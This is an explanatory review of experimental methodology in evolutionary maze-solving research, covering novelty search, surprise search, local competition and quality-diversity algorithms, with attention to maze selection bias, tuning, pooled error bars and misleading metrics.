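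Because the mazes are spread evenly across route lengths, each length counts equally in an overall success rate. The generator's raw output would contain some lengths more often than others, and an average over it would mostly reflect those. Anyone interested in a different distribution, such as one made up mostly of short routes, would have to reweight the results.

### What the runs showed

Novelty search solved significantly more of the mazes than either of the other methods (p < 0.001). It also made better use of extra generations. Lehman and Stanley give the success rates only as plots. The plot comparing the three generation limits has a scale that ends at 60%, so even the best method left at least 40% of the mazes unsolved in the longest runs.

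Their explanation is that the other methods waste trials. Random selection keeps producing programs that do the same thing, and objective search keeps trying to get out of dead ends, while novelty search always rewards something new. This is plausible, but they measured only how often each method succeeded, not how it spent its trials. They could have checked the explanation directly by counting how many different squares each method's robots had reached by a given generation.

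All three methods did worse as the shortest route got longer. Few mazes with a shortest route above 80 were reliably solved by any of them.

The claim that novelty search "scales" better needs some care. The researchers fitted a straight line to each method's success rate against path length and found significantly different intercepts, with the line for novelty search higher. Suppose each method's success rate falls by one percentage point for each extra square, and novelty search stays 20 points ahead. It will then reach any given success rate on routes 20 squares longer, so it does solve more complex mazes, but both methods' success rates fall at the same pace as routes get longer.

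The original idea was that distance becomes more misleading as mazes get harder. If so, the gap between the methods should widen with path length, at least at first, and the slopes of the lines should differ. A difference in intercepts doesn't test this. Comparing the slopes of straight lines would also be flawed, because success rates cannot fall below zero. A method that already fails on nearly every maze can't do much worse, so the gap has to close again beyond a length of 80, where almost every run fails. The experiment supports this theory much less well than it supports the practical claim that novelty search solves more of these mazes.

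### Path length as a measure of difficulty

Lehman and Stanley measured a maze's complexity by the length of its shortest route because a longer route may need a more complicated program, and because path length turned out to predict failure well. For each of the three methods, a linear fit on path length explained more than three-quarters of the variation in success (adjusted R² above 0.75).

The second reason makes part of the result circular. If researchers keep a measure because every method does worse as it increases, they can't present that decline as a discovery about complexity. Another measure, such as the number of subdivisions, might have shown a gentler decline or none. The comparison between methods is better supported, because path length predicted failure for all three.

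Path length also does not separate distance from deception. A straight corridor can have a path length of 60, yet a robot that starts out facing the right way can solve it with a program that contains only *Move*. The four-by-four maze above has a path length of only 8 but a trap one step from the start. Dividing path length by the straight-line distance from start to goal roughly distinguishes such cases, giving 1 for the corridor and nearly 6 for the small maze. A researcher could test whether deception causes objective search to fail by comparing mazes with equal path lengths and very different ratios. In the 360 mazes, some routes are probably long because they wind and others because the start and goal are far apart.

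The robot is also limited to 200 steps. A route of 90 squares takes at least 90 moves. If each turn also takes a step, a route with 40 turns needs at least 130 steps, and a robot that wanders into one long dead end will run out of time.

The effect is clearest for the old trick of keeping one hand on the wall, which a program of nine instructions can carry out. The robot turns right and moves if nothing is in the way. Otherwise it turns back to the left, then moves if it can or turns left again if it can't. Repeated for long enough, this takes the robot through every square of a fully divided maze, including the goal. But in a corridor with a wall on the right, the robot needs three steps to advance one square: a right turn, a left turn and a move. In 200 steps it covers about 66 squares, even if it never enters a dead end. The program would therefore run out of steps on almost any route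 much longer than that, although it can solve every fully divided maze if given enough steps.

Lehman and Stanley instead took the failures above 80 as tentative support for the idea that, beyond some level of complexity, it may be futile to try to reach a specific goal from a random starting point. The time limit is a simpler explanation. Running the same mazes with 1,000 steps, or with a limit that grows with the length of the route, would help to decide between the two. So would longer evolutionary runs, since novelty search was still improving with extra generations.

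### More mazes or more runs

The researchers ran each method 3,600 times. If they had divided those runs among only four mazes, 900 in each, they would have measured the success rates in those mazes very accurately but learned little about mazes in general.

The formula for the variance of an average success rate shows how much precision that would have cost. Suppose the variance between mazes, τ², is 0.09 and the variance within a maze, *v*, is 0.15. These are assumed values, but they are consistent with each other: they describe a method that succeeds in 40% of all runs, with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points from maze to maze. The standard errors for four mazes and for 360 are then

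$$\sqrt{\frac{0.09}{4}+\frac{0.15}{3600}}\approx 0.150 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sqrt{\frac{0.09}{360}+\frac{0.15}{3600}}\approx 0.017$$

The total number of runs is the same in every row of this table:

| Mazes | Runs in each maze | Standard error of the average |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 900 | 0.150 |
| 40 | 90 | 0.048 |
| 360 | 10 | 0.017 |
| 3,600 | 1 | 0.008 |

With four mazes, a measured success rate of 40% is compatible with a true rate from about 10% to 70%, while with 360 mazes the range narrows to about 37% to 43%. The experiment's estimate was probably a little more precise than this, because the researchers fixed the number of mazes at each path length. If path length accounts for three-quarters of the variance between mazes, only the remaining quarter contributes to the error, and the standard error falls to about 1 percentage point.

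Running both methods in the same mazes also helps, because a maze that is hard for one is often hard for the other, and subtracting one success rate from the other removes this shared difficulty. But four mazes are still too few. If the two methods' success rates had a correlation of 0.8 across mazes, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.095 with four mazes, against 0.014 with 360. A four-maze study could therefore easily miss a real advantage of ten percentage points that would be clear with 360. Later studies used fewer mazes. *Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* (2017) used sixty, which, under the same assumed variances, would keep the standard error of a single method's average above about 0.039 no matter how many runs were done.

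According to the table, the best plan is one run in each of 3,600 mazes. This is a known result. *Experiments on Metaheuristics*, a review by Chiarandini, Paquete and colleagues of how to test general-purpose search methods, recommends running each algorithm once per problem if the total number of runs is fixed. *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* (2026) applies the same idea to programs that write software, using twenty generated variants of each task with one run on each. A single run per variant gives an unbiased average, and repeats would only make the estimate for each variant more precise.

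Repeats start to pay when new problems are expensive. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, work out the best number of runs per problem as

$$R^* = \sqrt{\frac{v}{\tau^2}\cdot\frac{c_p}{c_g}}$$

where *v* and τ² are now the variances within and between problems, $c_p$ is the cost of a new problem and $c_g$ is the cost of one run. With the variances assumed above, ten runs per maze would be the best choice only if making a maze cost as much as sixty runs. In fact a computer makes a maze almost instantly, even if it has to discard many to find one with the right path length, while a single run can involve 300,000 trials.

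Lehman and Stanley wanted more than an average. For an average alone, they used too few mazes and too many runs in each. But Campelo and Wanner (2020) point out that designing an experiment only to estimate the average, an approach they attribute to Birattari, gives very little information about how each algorithm behaves on each problem. A single run in a maze shows only whether the method succeeded that time. Without repeated runs, Lehman and Stanley could not have said that few long mazes were solved reliably. Even ten runs give only a rough estimate for a single maze. A method that succeeds in all ten might have a true success rate as low as 69%, and one that fails in all ten might have a rate as high as 31%.

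Repeated runs on the same maze are also easy to mistake for independent evidence. With the assumed variances, treating all 3,600 runs as independent would give a standard error of 0.008, less than half the correct 0.017. Zhou and colleagues measured the effect of this mistake on real data from 16 language models, each of which attempted 99 programming problems five times with each of two prompts. Confidence intervals that pooled all the runs were typically about half as wide as they should have been for a claim about new problems. They were about twice as wide as necessary for a claim about those 99 problems only. With correct intervals, 12 of the 15 pairs of adjacent models in the ranking were too close to tell apart.

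In that data, about 80% of the problems, on average, had the same outcome in all five attempts, so even unlimited repetition could have narrowed the typical model's confidence interval by only 14%. Evolutionary runs in the same maze may well vary more. Making two or three runs in each of a sample of mazes before settling the design would show whether they do.

The significance test for the 360 mazes raises the same issue. Lehman and Stanley used Fisher's exact test, which compares two sets of successes and failures and assumes they are all independent. The test overstates the evidence if they counted runs, and if they counted mazes, it doesn't account for both methods facing the same ones. A sign test on the 360 pairs of success rates, like the one Whiteson and colleagues used for their agents, would avoid both problems.

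### Solvers that carry over to other mazes

Evolution restarted from random programs in each new maze, so the experiment tests the generality of the algorithm. The researchers never tried a finished program in a second maze, and many of the successful programs may have been useless anywhere else. Evolution can nest *Prog2* to build a fixed list of moves, such as forward twice, left, forward five times, that fits one floor plan and never checks for walls. A robot that follows the right list counts as a full success.

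The 200-step limit even favours programs that memorize a list of moves on long routes, because they use no steps checking for walls. The wall follower would solve any fully divided maze given enough time, but it runs out of steps after about 66 squares. Selecting for success in one maze within this limit is therefore a poor way to look for a general solver.

In work published in 2014 and 2015, David Shorten and Geoff Nitschke looked for controllers that would also solve mazes other than the ones in which they had evolved. Their *Evolving Generalised Maze Solvers* (2015) compares a fitness function, novelty search and a hybrid of the two. Novelty search and the hybrid produced significantly more behaviours that carried over to larger and more difficult sets of mazes than the fitness function did.

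A frozen, deterministic controller needs only one trial per maze, so testing it in 360 new mazes takes 360 trials, whereas evolving a new controller for each maze could take over a hundred million. But those 360 trials measure only one controller from one evolutionary run, and the next run might produce a much worse one. To conclude that an algorithm tends to produce general solvers, a researcher needs to test controllers from many separate runs in many mazes.

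Other evidence suggests that novelty search can give robots skills that transfer. Lehman and Stanley cite 2010 work by John Doucette in which novelty search found more general programs than objective search. Robots evolved by novelty search in one maze also explore significantly more of a new maze than robots with random controllers, and a new novelty search in that maze succeeds sooner if it starts with the evolved robots. However, random controllers are a weak baseline, and a robot can explore more of a maze without solving it.

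## Surprise search and two sets of sixty generated mazes

In 2017 and 2018, Gravina and colleagues at the University of Malta ran two large experiments on evolved maze robots. Each experiment tested every method fifty times on each of sixty generated mazes, for a total of 3,000 runs per method. In 2017 the group used the mazes more or less as generated. In 2018 they generated more than 800 and selected sixty based on which algorithms had solved them. The difference in performance between algorithms depended a good deal on the set of mazes.

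### Surprise search

Novelty search rewards a robot for finishing far from where earlier robots finished. Surprise search, the group's alternative, rewards it for finishing far from where the algorithm predicts that robots will finish. *Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* (2017) illustrates the difference with a game of turning over cards one at a time. If every card so far has been different, the player expects another new one. Another new card would therefore be novel but not surprising, while a repeat would surprise the player even though the card had appeared before.

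In the maze, the predictions come from the recent movement of the population:

1. The algorithm sorts the final positions of the robots in each of the last two generations into *k* clusters and finds the centre of each cluster.
2. It pairs each older centre with the newer centre that developed from it, and assumes that the cluster will move on by the same distance in the same direction. A centre that moved from (40, 60) to (50, 65) gives the prediction (60, 70).
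3. It scores each robot in the new generation by its mean distance from the *n* nearest predictions.

As a formula, the surprise score of robot *i* is

$$s(i) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \mathrm{dist}(i, p_{i,j})$$

where $p_{i,j}$ is the *j*-th nearest prediction to the robot's final position. The first two generations get random scores, because there is no movement yet to project forward. The predictions take no account of walls and can even lie outside the maze. The group mostly used *k* = 200 and *n* = 2. With only 250 robots in the population, most clusters then contain just one or two of them.

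In surprise search, a robot can score well by returning to a corridor that the population has left, because the predicted positions lie further ahead. Novelty search discourages this backtracking by keeping an archive of past positions. The group suspects, but says it has no direct evidence, that backtracking makes surprise search effective, because a later and larger network may get further along an old corridor than an earlier one did.

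### Four hand-designed mazes

In *Surprise Search*, Gravina, Liapis and Yannakakis first tried the method in only two navigation tasks. The 2017 paper used four mazes: the medium and hard mazes from the 2008 novelty search experiment, and two that the group drew and called "very hard" and "extremely hard". The shortest route is 360 units long in the hard maze, 442 in the very hard one and 552 in the extremely hard one.

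The group chose separate settings for each maze. They tried six numbers of neighbours for novelty search and 24 combinations of *k* and *n* for surprise search, ran each option fifty times, and kept the one that solved the maze most often. They lengthened the trials in their own two mazes from 400 steps to 500 in one and 1,000 in the other, so that at least one algorithm would do reasonably well. Then they ran each method a hundred times per maze. The table shows how many of those runs succeeded in the three harder mazes.

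| Maze | Surprise search | Surprise search without prediction | Novelty search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 99 | 61 | 93 |
| Very hard | 99 | 88 | 85 |
| Extremely hard | 67 | 39 | 48 |

Objective search never solved either of the mazes that the group had drawn.

The difference between 99 and 85 is too large to attribute to chance within that one maze. But the inventors of the winning algorithm drew the maze and tuned both algorithms to it. They chose from 24 settings for surprise search and six for the other algorithm, so tuning is likely to have helped surprise search more.

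The middle column comes from a control that measures distance from the current cluster centres instead of the predicted ones. In the hard maze, leaving out the prediction reduced successes by 38 and left the method far behind novelty search. In the very hard maze, it reduced successes by only 11, and the method stayed about level with novelty search. Results from so few mazes can't show which effect is typical.

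### Sixty mazes with fixed settings

The group worried that results from four mazes might not be general, so they did no further tuning for the sixty generated mazes. Surprise search kept the settings that had worked in the very hard maze, and novelty search kept its usual 15 neighbours. Because only the hand-designed mazes had been used for tuning, neither method could benefit from settings fitted to the test mazes.

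The generator used recursive division with 2 to 6 subdivisions. The group chose this range after some experimenting, to avoid mazes that every method solved quickly and mazes that none could solve. The paper gives the trial length as 200 steps, but Gravina's doctoral thesis, *Searching for the Unexpected* (2019), gives it as 300 for the same results.

| Method | Successes in 3,000 runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
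| Surprise search | 1,997 | 67% |
| Surprise search without prediction | 1,907 | 64% |
| Novelty search | 1,838 | 61% |
| Objective search | 1,676 | 56% |
| Random scores | 741 | 25% |

Surprise search had more successes than novelty search in 24 of the sixty mazes (40%), fewer in five (8%), and the same number in the other 31. If the two methods were equally good, a split this lopsided would occur less than once in a thousand experiments. The advantage is therefore real for mazes of this kind, but it is much smaller than in the hand-designed mazes. Surprise search led by about 5 percentage points on average, compared with 14 in the very hard hand-designed maze and 19 in the extremely hard one.

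The results for objective search changed more. It failed in all 200 runs in the two mazes the group drew, but succeeded in more than half of its runs in the generated mazes. It even did better than novelty search in 15% of the generated mazes.

The prediction step also mattered less than the hard maze had suggested. Full surprise search had 159 more successes than novelty search, and the method without prediction still had 69 more. Some of the advantage must therefore come from another part of the method, perhaps the lack of a permanent archive.

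The 2017 paper also reports that surprise search needed about 6% fewer trials, with an average of 71,865 against 76,225 for novelty search. These averages appear to count every failed run as the full 150,000 trials, since random selection could hardly have averaged 123,558 otherwise. If so, the average for successful runs alone is

$$\frac{3000 \times 71{,}865 - 1003 \times 150{,}000}{1997} \approx 32{,}600$$

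for surprise search, and about 29,600 for novelty search by the same calculation. The saving would then come entirely from having fewer failures. This doesn't make surprise search the slower method in any given maze, because its extra successes may have come late, in mazes where novelty search ran out of time. The paper calls the overall difference significant, but Gravina claims significance only for the lead over objective search.

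### Novelty search with local competition

For the second experiment, the group combined surprise with a method that includes the goal in the score again. *Evolving a Diversity of Creatures through Novelty Search and Local Competition* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) introduced this method, NS-LC, to evolve the bodies of simulated creatures. Rewarding only novel bodies produced many shapes, but few of them could move. When all the creatures competed on distance travelled, one body plan usually took over, even with an added reward for novelty.

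Lehman and Stanley therefore gave each creature one score for the novelty of its body and another for how many of its 15 nearest neighbours (the creatures with the most similar bodies) it outperformed. A tall hopping creature then competes with other tall creatures rather than squat four-legged ones. Single runs produced a mix of hoppers, crab-like creatures and quadrupeds, although the best of them did not travel as far as the best from global competition.

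In the maze, a robot's neighbours are the robots that finished near it, and its second score is the number of them that finished farther from the goal. A robot that stops in a remote corridor, 150 units from the goal, scores 12 if it is closer to the goal than 12 of its 15 neighbours. Another robot, stuck in a crowded dead end 30 units from the goal, may be closer than only five of its neighbours and score 5. Objective search would prefer the robot in the dead end.

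The algorithm selects on both scores at once, favouring robots that no other robot dominates. One robot dominates another if it is at least as good on both scores and better on one. A very novel robot can survive with a poor competition score, and a robot in a familiar place can survive by being the best one there.

Gravina and colleagues tested three variants in 2018. SS-LC replaces novelty with surprise, NSS-LC uses a weighted sum of the two, and NS-SS-LC scores them separately, giving it three scores in total.

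### Keeping sixty mazes out of more than 800

Some of the 2017 mazes could not distinguish between algorithms at all. In nine of them, surprise search had exactly as many successes as random selection, most likely because both always succeeded there or always failed. For the 2018 experiment, the group wanted mazes that were deceptive but still possible to solve. They set the generator to between 5 and 12 subdivisions and kept a maze only if it passed two tests:

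- Objective search failed in all of 50 runs.
- NS-LC, with its published settings, succeeded in at least one of 50 runs.

The first test was meant to show that a maze was deceptive. The second was meant to remove mazes whose routes were too long for a trial of 300 steps, since objective search would fail in those too. The group's informal assessment was that mazes with few subdivisions tended to fail the first test, and mazes with many tended to fail the second.

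There are good reasons to call a maze deceptive when objective search fails on it. A program can apply this definition to hundreds of mazes without anyone writing a rule for recognizing misleading dead ends. The definition also relies on the robot's performance rather than the maze's appearance, which can mislead people, as it did with the medium maze of 2008.

A drawback of this definition is that a maze is deceptive only for a particular algorithm with a particular budget. Objective search had solved the same maze every time in 2008, but it failed in 29 of 100 runs in the 2017 experiment. The likely reason is that each run stopped after 75,000 trials instead of 250,000, and objective search had needed about 56,000 on average in 2008.

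Objective search can fail even when distances to the goal are not misleading. In 2017 the group used objective search's failures as a measure of deceptiveness and compared them with the successes of novelty search and surprise search. The failures accounted for more than 85% of the variation in the successes of each method. Novelty search never uses distances to the goal, so it should have had little trouble in these mazes if misleading distances were the main cause of the failures. The measure evidently reflects mostly a general difficulty, such as long routes or awkward gaps, that affects all three methods.

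Fifty failures in a row are weaker evidence than they sound. If objective search really solved a maze in 6% of runs, it would still fail fifty times running about 5% of the time. The second test is even more a matter of luck. NS-LC might solve a certain maze in 1% of runs. The chance of at least one success in fifty is then

$$1 - 0.99^{50} \approx 0.39$$

so the group would keep about two in five such mazes and discard the rest, although they are equally difficult.

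In 20 of the sixty mazes, NS-LC succeeded once in fifty runs and objective search never did. That difference is no evidence that NS-LC copes better with those mazes. By Fisher's exact test, NS-LC would need at least six successes against none for the difference to be significant at the 5% level, and it had that many in only nine mazes.

The selection is also biased toward NS-LC. Suppose SS-LC solves a certain maze in 10% of runs and NS-LC never does. The second test would exclude that maze but keep one that only NS-LC can solve. The sixty mazes therefore leave out some in which a rival would have beaten NS-LC. Gravina and colleagues acknowledge that using NS-LC to choose the mazes may have helped it do well. They also published the sixty mazes, so anyone who tests a new algorithm on them will be using a biased set.

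They could have avoided much of this by discarding mazes whose shortest routes were too long for a robot to cover in 300 steps. They had already used a pathfinding program to compute the shortest route through each kept maze, and the same program would have worked for this. This filter wouldn't have removed every hopeless maze, but it wouldn't have favoured any of the competing algorithms.

Testing mazes this way also takes a lot of computation. Showing that objective search fails fifty times in a maze requires fifty full runs of 150,000 trials, or 7.5 million trials per kept maze and 450 million for all sixty, before the comparison begins. The group then omitted objective search from the results because it never solved any of the mazes. The first test had kept only mazes that objective search failed to solve, so this result adds no evidence about how often it fails.

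### Longer routes and more successes

In the 360-maze experiment, every method did worse as the shortest route got longer. But among the sixty kept mazes, NS-LC did better on longer routes, with a correlation of 0.32. The two tests alone can produce such a reversal. The invented numbers in this table show how, assuming that only long routes and cramped passages make a maze hard.

| Kind of maze | Objective search: successes in 50 | NS-LC: successes in 50 | Kept? |
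|---|---|---|---|
| Short and open | 30 | 50 | No |
| Long and open | 0 | 20 | Yes |
| Short and cramped | 0 | 2 | Yes |
| Long and cramped | 0 | 0 | No |

Longer routes reduce NS-LC's successes from 50 to 20 in open mazes and from 2 to 0 in cramped ones. But the kept mazes are either open with long routes or cramped with short ones, and among those NS-LC succeeds ten times as often on the long routes.

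The real mazes show signs of this. Among the kept mazes, those with more subdivisions tended to have shorter routes, with a correlation of −0.39. One would expect the opposite, because adding a wall to a maze can lengthen its shortest route but never shorten it. The two mazes with 5 subdivisions had routes of 403 units on average, while the ten with 10 subdivisions averaged 318. Gravina and colleagues give much the same explanation as above, that a maze with many walls was likely to be too hard even for NS-LC, perhaps because of its narrower corridors, and would be excluded.

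However, the number of subdivisions is a poor measure of how hard a maze was for NS-LC. Its correlation with NS-LC's successes was only −0.11, which is not significant. A few unusual mazes may also have influenced the result for route length. One maze that NS-LC solved in all fifty runs has a route of 453 units, compared with an average of about 341 for the whole set.

### Tuning on the ten easiest mazes

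The group could find no published values for some of the new algorithms' settings, including the number of neighbours that a robot competes with and, for NSS-LC only, the weight of novelty against surprise. They tried four numbers of neighbours for each method and five weights for NSS-LC, which gave twenty combinations for NSS-LC and four options for each of the others.

They tuned on the ten mazes that NS-LC had solved most often, with fifty runs per maze for each combination of settings. This was sensible, because in a maze that NS-LC solves once in fifty runs, chance would hide the effect of any setting. But those ten mazes stayed in the final test. The group made new runs on them, which protects against settings that had merely been lucky, but not against environment overfitting.

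The ten mazes on which the group tuned the algorithms also account for much more than a sixth of the result. In the selection runs, NS-LC solved them 50, 40, 32, 22, 17, 16, 15, 14, 12 and 5 times, or 223 times in all. Its total for the sixty mazes was about 356, so these ten supplied more than 60% of its successes.

Reporting the other fifty mazes separately would have given a cleaner but weak test, since NS-LC averaged fewer than three successes per maze on them. It would have been better to generate another batch of moderately difficult mazes just for tuning, but finding sixty mazes took more than 800 candidates, so even ten more would have required a lot of computing.

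The group tested parts of the algorithms on the same ten mazes. Adding local competition significantly improved the methods that had searched only for novelty or surprise. Adding an archive of past positions to SS-LC made it much worse. This fits the idea that surprise search benefits from backtracking, because an archive penalizes a robot for returning to old places. The evidence is indirect, since the group did not measure how often robots went back.

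### Totals in the selected and unselected mazes

NSS-LC came first in the final comparison. Gravina later ran the same algorithms with the same settings in the sixty mazes from 2017, because he considered the 2018 mazes "biased by the selection policy". In this second comparison, the test mazes were also separate from the tuning mazes. The table gives the number of successes out of 3,000 runs.

| Method | 2018 mazes, chosen by the two tests | 2017 mazes |
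|---|---|---|
| NSS-LC | 451 | 2,195 |
| NS-SS-LC | 405 | 2,157 |
| NS-LC | 400 | 2,152 |
| SS-LC | 344 | 2,146 |
| Novelty search | 149 | 1,838 |

Gravina and colleagues report that NSS-LC needed significantly fewer trials than every other method in the 2018 mazes. They pooled all 3,000 runs for each method into one sample instead of averaging over mazes, because some mazes were much harder than others and the averages varied a great deal. But pooling makes the error bars too small, as it would have with the 360 mazes.

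In the selection runs, NS-LC averaged 5.93 successes per maze, with a 95% margin of error of 2.45, calculated from the differences between mazes. Over 3,000 runs, that is about 356 successes, plus or minus 147. Treating the runs as 3,000 independent attempts would give a margin of about 35, less than a quarter as wide.

A maze-by-maze comparison avoids this mistake. NSS-LC had more successes than NS-LC in 29 of the sixty mazes, fewer in 18 and the same number in 13. Two equally good methods would produce a split at least this uneven about one time in seven. NSS-LC may well be better, but the evidence is much weaker than the 2017 evidence that surprise search beats novelty search.

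The way the mazes were selected does not seem to have greatly inflated NS-LC's results, because its total rose from about 356 to 400 in fresh runs. NS-LC needed some luck to get the hardest mazes into the set. It should average half a success in fifty runs on a maze that it solves 1% of the time, but the mazes of this kind that pass the second test will have averaged nearly 1.3 successes in the runs that got them in. That luck doesn't carry over to new runs, so if it had greatly inflated NS-LC's total, the total should have dropped.

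This is good evidence against a large effect of that sort, but it is imperfect because NS-LC now competed with 5 neighbours instead of 15, a change that had made little difference in tuning. A large drop was unlikely anyway, since even if all twenty mazes with a single success had a true success rate of 1%, the total would have fallen by only about ten. The fresh runs also provide no evidence about the mazes excluded from the second test, because no one ran the rival algorithms on them.

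The 2017 mazes give some idea of how selection affected the results. NSS-LC's lead over NS-LC hardly changed, from 51 successes in the selected mazes to 43 in the unselected ones. As a percentage, the lead fell from 13% to 2% because the unselected mazes are much easier, which makes 43 a small fraction of the 2,152 successes.

SS-LC's position changed more. It had 56 fewer successes than NS-LC in the selected mazes and only six fewer in the 2017 mazes. Novelty search also did better against NS-LC in the 2017 mazes. NS-LC beat it in 83% of the selected mazes and lost in 2%, but won in only 43% of the 2017 mazes and lost in 37%. NS-LC still had 314 more successes in total in the 2017 mazes, so it must have won by large margins in some and lost by small margins in others.

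Gravina's explanation is that most of the 2017 mazes are too easy to reveal differences between the algorithms. This is probably right for novelty search, which does poorly mainly in difficult mazes. For SS-LC, the way the mazes were selected is an equally good explanation, because the second test removed any maze that SS-LC could solve and NS-LC could not. Repeating the selection with SS-LC instead of NS-LC in the second test would help to decide between these explanations. If SS-LC then came out ahead, its poor results in 2018 would be due more to the choice of mazes than to the algorithm.

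## One hundred generated mazes and the choice of what to measure

The choice of score can change a ranking of algorithms, as can the choice of mazes. In *Overcoming Deceptive Rewards with Quality-Diversity*, Feiden and Garcke (2023) ran several learning algorithms in the same 100 generated mazes. The algorithms that solved the most mazes did not always have the highest average reward, or the highest score on the measure researchers normally use for this kind of algorithm.

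### The task

Each maze is a 6-by-6 grid of squares with walls between some of them. The agent starts in one corner and has to reach the opposite one. It can move up to half a square per step along each axis, and it slides along any wall it hits. It has 72 steps, which is enough for any maze, since even a route through almost every square takes fewer than 70. In the 360-maze experiment, the time limit may have made some mazes impossible.

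An agent that reaches the goal square gets a reward of 1. Otherwise its reward depends only on where it ends up:

$$r = 1 - \frac{|x_{\text{goal}} - x_{\text{end}}|}{|x_{\text{goal}} - x_{\text{start}}|}$$

The distances are again straight lines that ignore walls, so an agent in the middle of a square next to the goal gets about 0.86 even with a wall in between.

A small neural network with two hidden layers of 16 units controls the agent. Its only input is the agent's position, so it can't sense walls. A finished network effectively encodes a route through one maze, so the experiment tests how well the algorithms work across different mazes, not whether a trained agent can solve mazes it wasn't trained on.

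Feiden and Garcke ran each method six times in every maze, with different seeds, for 600 runs per method. Each run had 14.4 million steps of experience, or 200,000 full attempts at the maze.

### MAP-Elites and Voronoi-Elites

Quality-diversity algorithms look for a large collection of solutions that behave differently, each as good as possible for its kind. NS-LC, from the surprise search experiments, is an early example. MAP-Elites, which Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune introduced in 2015, is simpler:

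1. Divide the possible behaviours into cells. For final positions, Feiden and Garcke used 2,304 cells, or 64 per square of the maze.
2. Pick a stored network at random, copy it, and add random noise to the copy's weights.
3. Run the copy and find the cell that matches its behaviour. Keep the copy if the cell is empty or if it scores higher than the network already there, which it then replaces.

A network that leads away from the goal competes only with others in its own cell, so the many networks stuck near the goal can't replace it.

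Voronoi-Elites does without the grid. Feiden and Garcke's version works like this:

1. Copy a random network from the archive, add noise, and put the copy in the archive.
2. If the archive now holds more than 72 networks, find the two that behave most alike and delete the one with the lower score.
3. Every 20 generations, continue deleting in this way until only 20 networks are left.

The third step is an "extinction event". Feiden and Garcke credit these events with better exploration, but they give no results for a version without them. Their two algorithms also differ in archive size, so the comparison can't show which difference matters.

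*Overcoming Deceptiveness in Fitness Optimization with Unsupervised Quality-Diversity* (Coiffard, Templier and Cully, 2025) tested extinction events directly, using another algorithm without a grid. Each extinction removed all but the best solution and a random 5% of the rest. In one fixed maze, the algorithm reached the goal in significantly fewer trials with extinctions than without. In two tasks where simulated robots had to run, extinctions made no significant difference.

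### Solutions seen and solutions returned

Feiden and Garcke compared these algorithms with soft actor-critic (SAC), a reinforcement learning algorithm that explores by acting partly at random, and with evolution strategies. An evolution strategy tries many small random changes to a network's weights and then shifts the weights toward the better ones. "Better" meant a higher reward in one version, more novel behaviour in another, and both in a third.

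| Method | Behaviour described by | Mazes solved by the returned network | Mazes where the search saw a solution | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | – | 16.3% | 18.3% | 0.580 |
| Evolution strategy, reward | – | 17.7% | 60.0% | 0.524 |
| Evolution strategy, novelty | Final position | 19.7% | 64.2% | 0.243 |
| Evolution strategy, both | Final position | 21.9% | 63.5% | 0.481 |
| MAP-Elites | Final position | 86.8% | 86.8% | 0.969 |
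| MAP-Elites | Mean position and movement | 87.8% | 87.8% | 0.974 |
| MAP-Elites | Main directions | 86.8% | 86.8% | 0.967 |
| Voronoi-Elites | Final position | 94.2% | 94.2% | 0.991 |
| Voronoi-Elites | Mean position and movement | 91.5% | 91.5% | 0.983 |
| Voronoi-Elites | Main directions | 89.5% | 89.5% | 0.973 |
| Voronoi-Elites | Whole path | 90.0% | 90.0% | 0.981 |

An evolution strategy may try a network that reaches the goal, move on, and finish with one that doesn't. MAP-Elites and Voronoi-Elites never lose a network that reaches the goal, because no other network can score higher.

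This accounts for much of the difference between the methods. MAP-Elites with final positions solved 69 percentage points more mazes than the reward-driven evolution strategy, but the strategy had found solutions in another 42% of mazes and failed to return them. Saving a copy of the best network so far would cut the gap to about 27 points. That gap is still large and reflects better exploration by MAP-Elites, whereas the 69-point gap also includes the benefit of keeping what the search found. Coiffard and colleagues made this kind of correction for a reinforcement learning algorithm by storing its policies at regular intervals and reporting the best one.

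Saving networks would help SAC much less. It found solutions in only 18.3% of mazes, and some of those may have depended on lucky random actions that its network wouldn't repeat. The reward coming only at the end of each attempt may not be the only reason SAC did poorly. *Assessing Quality-Diversity Neuro-Evolution Algorithms Performance in Hard Exploration Problems* (Chalumeau, Flajolet and colleagues, 2022) reports that SAC also got stuck in a simple fixed maze that gave a distance-based reward at every step.

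### Average reward

The novelty-driven evolution strategy had by far the lowest average reward, yet it returned solutions to slightly more mazes than SAC, which had the highest average reward of the four methods that don't keep an archive of elites. That difference, roughly 118 successful runs against 98, could be due to chance. The evidence is firmer for the version that used both reward and novelty, which also had a lower average reward than SAC but solved 21.9% of the mazes against SAC's 16.3%. Chance is unlikely to explain that gap for these 100 mazes. The novelty-driven strategy's lead over SAC is much larger when the measure is solutions seen, at 64.2% against 18.3%.

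The average reward is misleading because it depends heavily on where the unsuccessful agents stop. Without the successful runs, which each count as 1, the average is about 0.50 for SAC and 0.06 for the novelty-driven strategy. Although neither group of unsuccessful agents had found a way through the maze, SAC's typically got halfway to the goal, measured in a straight line, while the others ended up about as far away as they had started.

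An average can also make a large improvement look small. In *Associative Constructive Evolution*, Lin, Nagata and Yang (2026) extended particle swarm optimization, in which many candidate solutions adjust to one another's successes. They added a component that learns which moves tend to work, then ran both versions thirty times in each of forty benchmark mazes. The success rate rose from 55.1% to 82.6%, while mean fitness rose only about 2%, from 9,496.5 to 9,711.7.

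### The quality-diversity score

Researchers usually judge quality-diversity algorithms by the QD-score. *Quality Diversity* (2016) gives the definition

$$\text{QD-score} = \sum_{i=1}^{t} Q_i$$

where *t* is the number of cells and $Q_i$ is the best score found in cell *i*, or zero if the cell is empty. An algorithm can raise it by filling more cells or by improving the solutions in them.

Feiden and Garcke divided this score by the population size because their archives varied greatly in size. MAP-Elites had its highest QD-score when it described behaviour by direction and its lowest when it used final positions, but it solved 86.8% of the mazes either way. Three versions of Voronoi-Elites scored between these two versions of MAP-Elites and solved more mazes than either.

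For example, suppose an archive sorted by final position holds one agent in the middle of every square. Its agents cover the whole maze and one of them has solved it, but their average score is only about 0.44 because most squares are far from the goal. Suppose another archive, sorted by direction, contains only agents that took different routes to the same dead end beside the goal. Their average score is 0.86, even though none of them has solved the maze.

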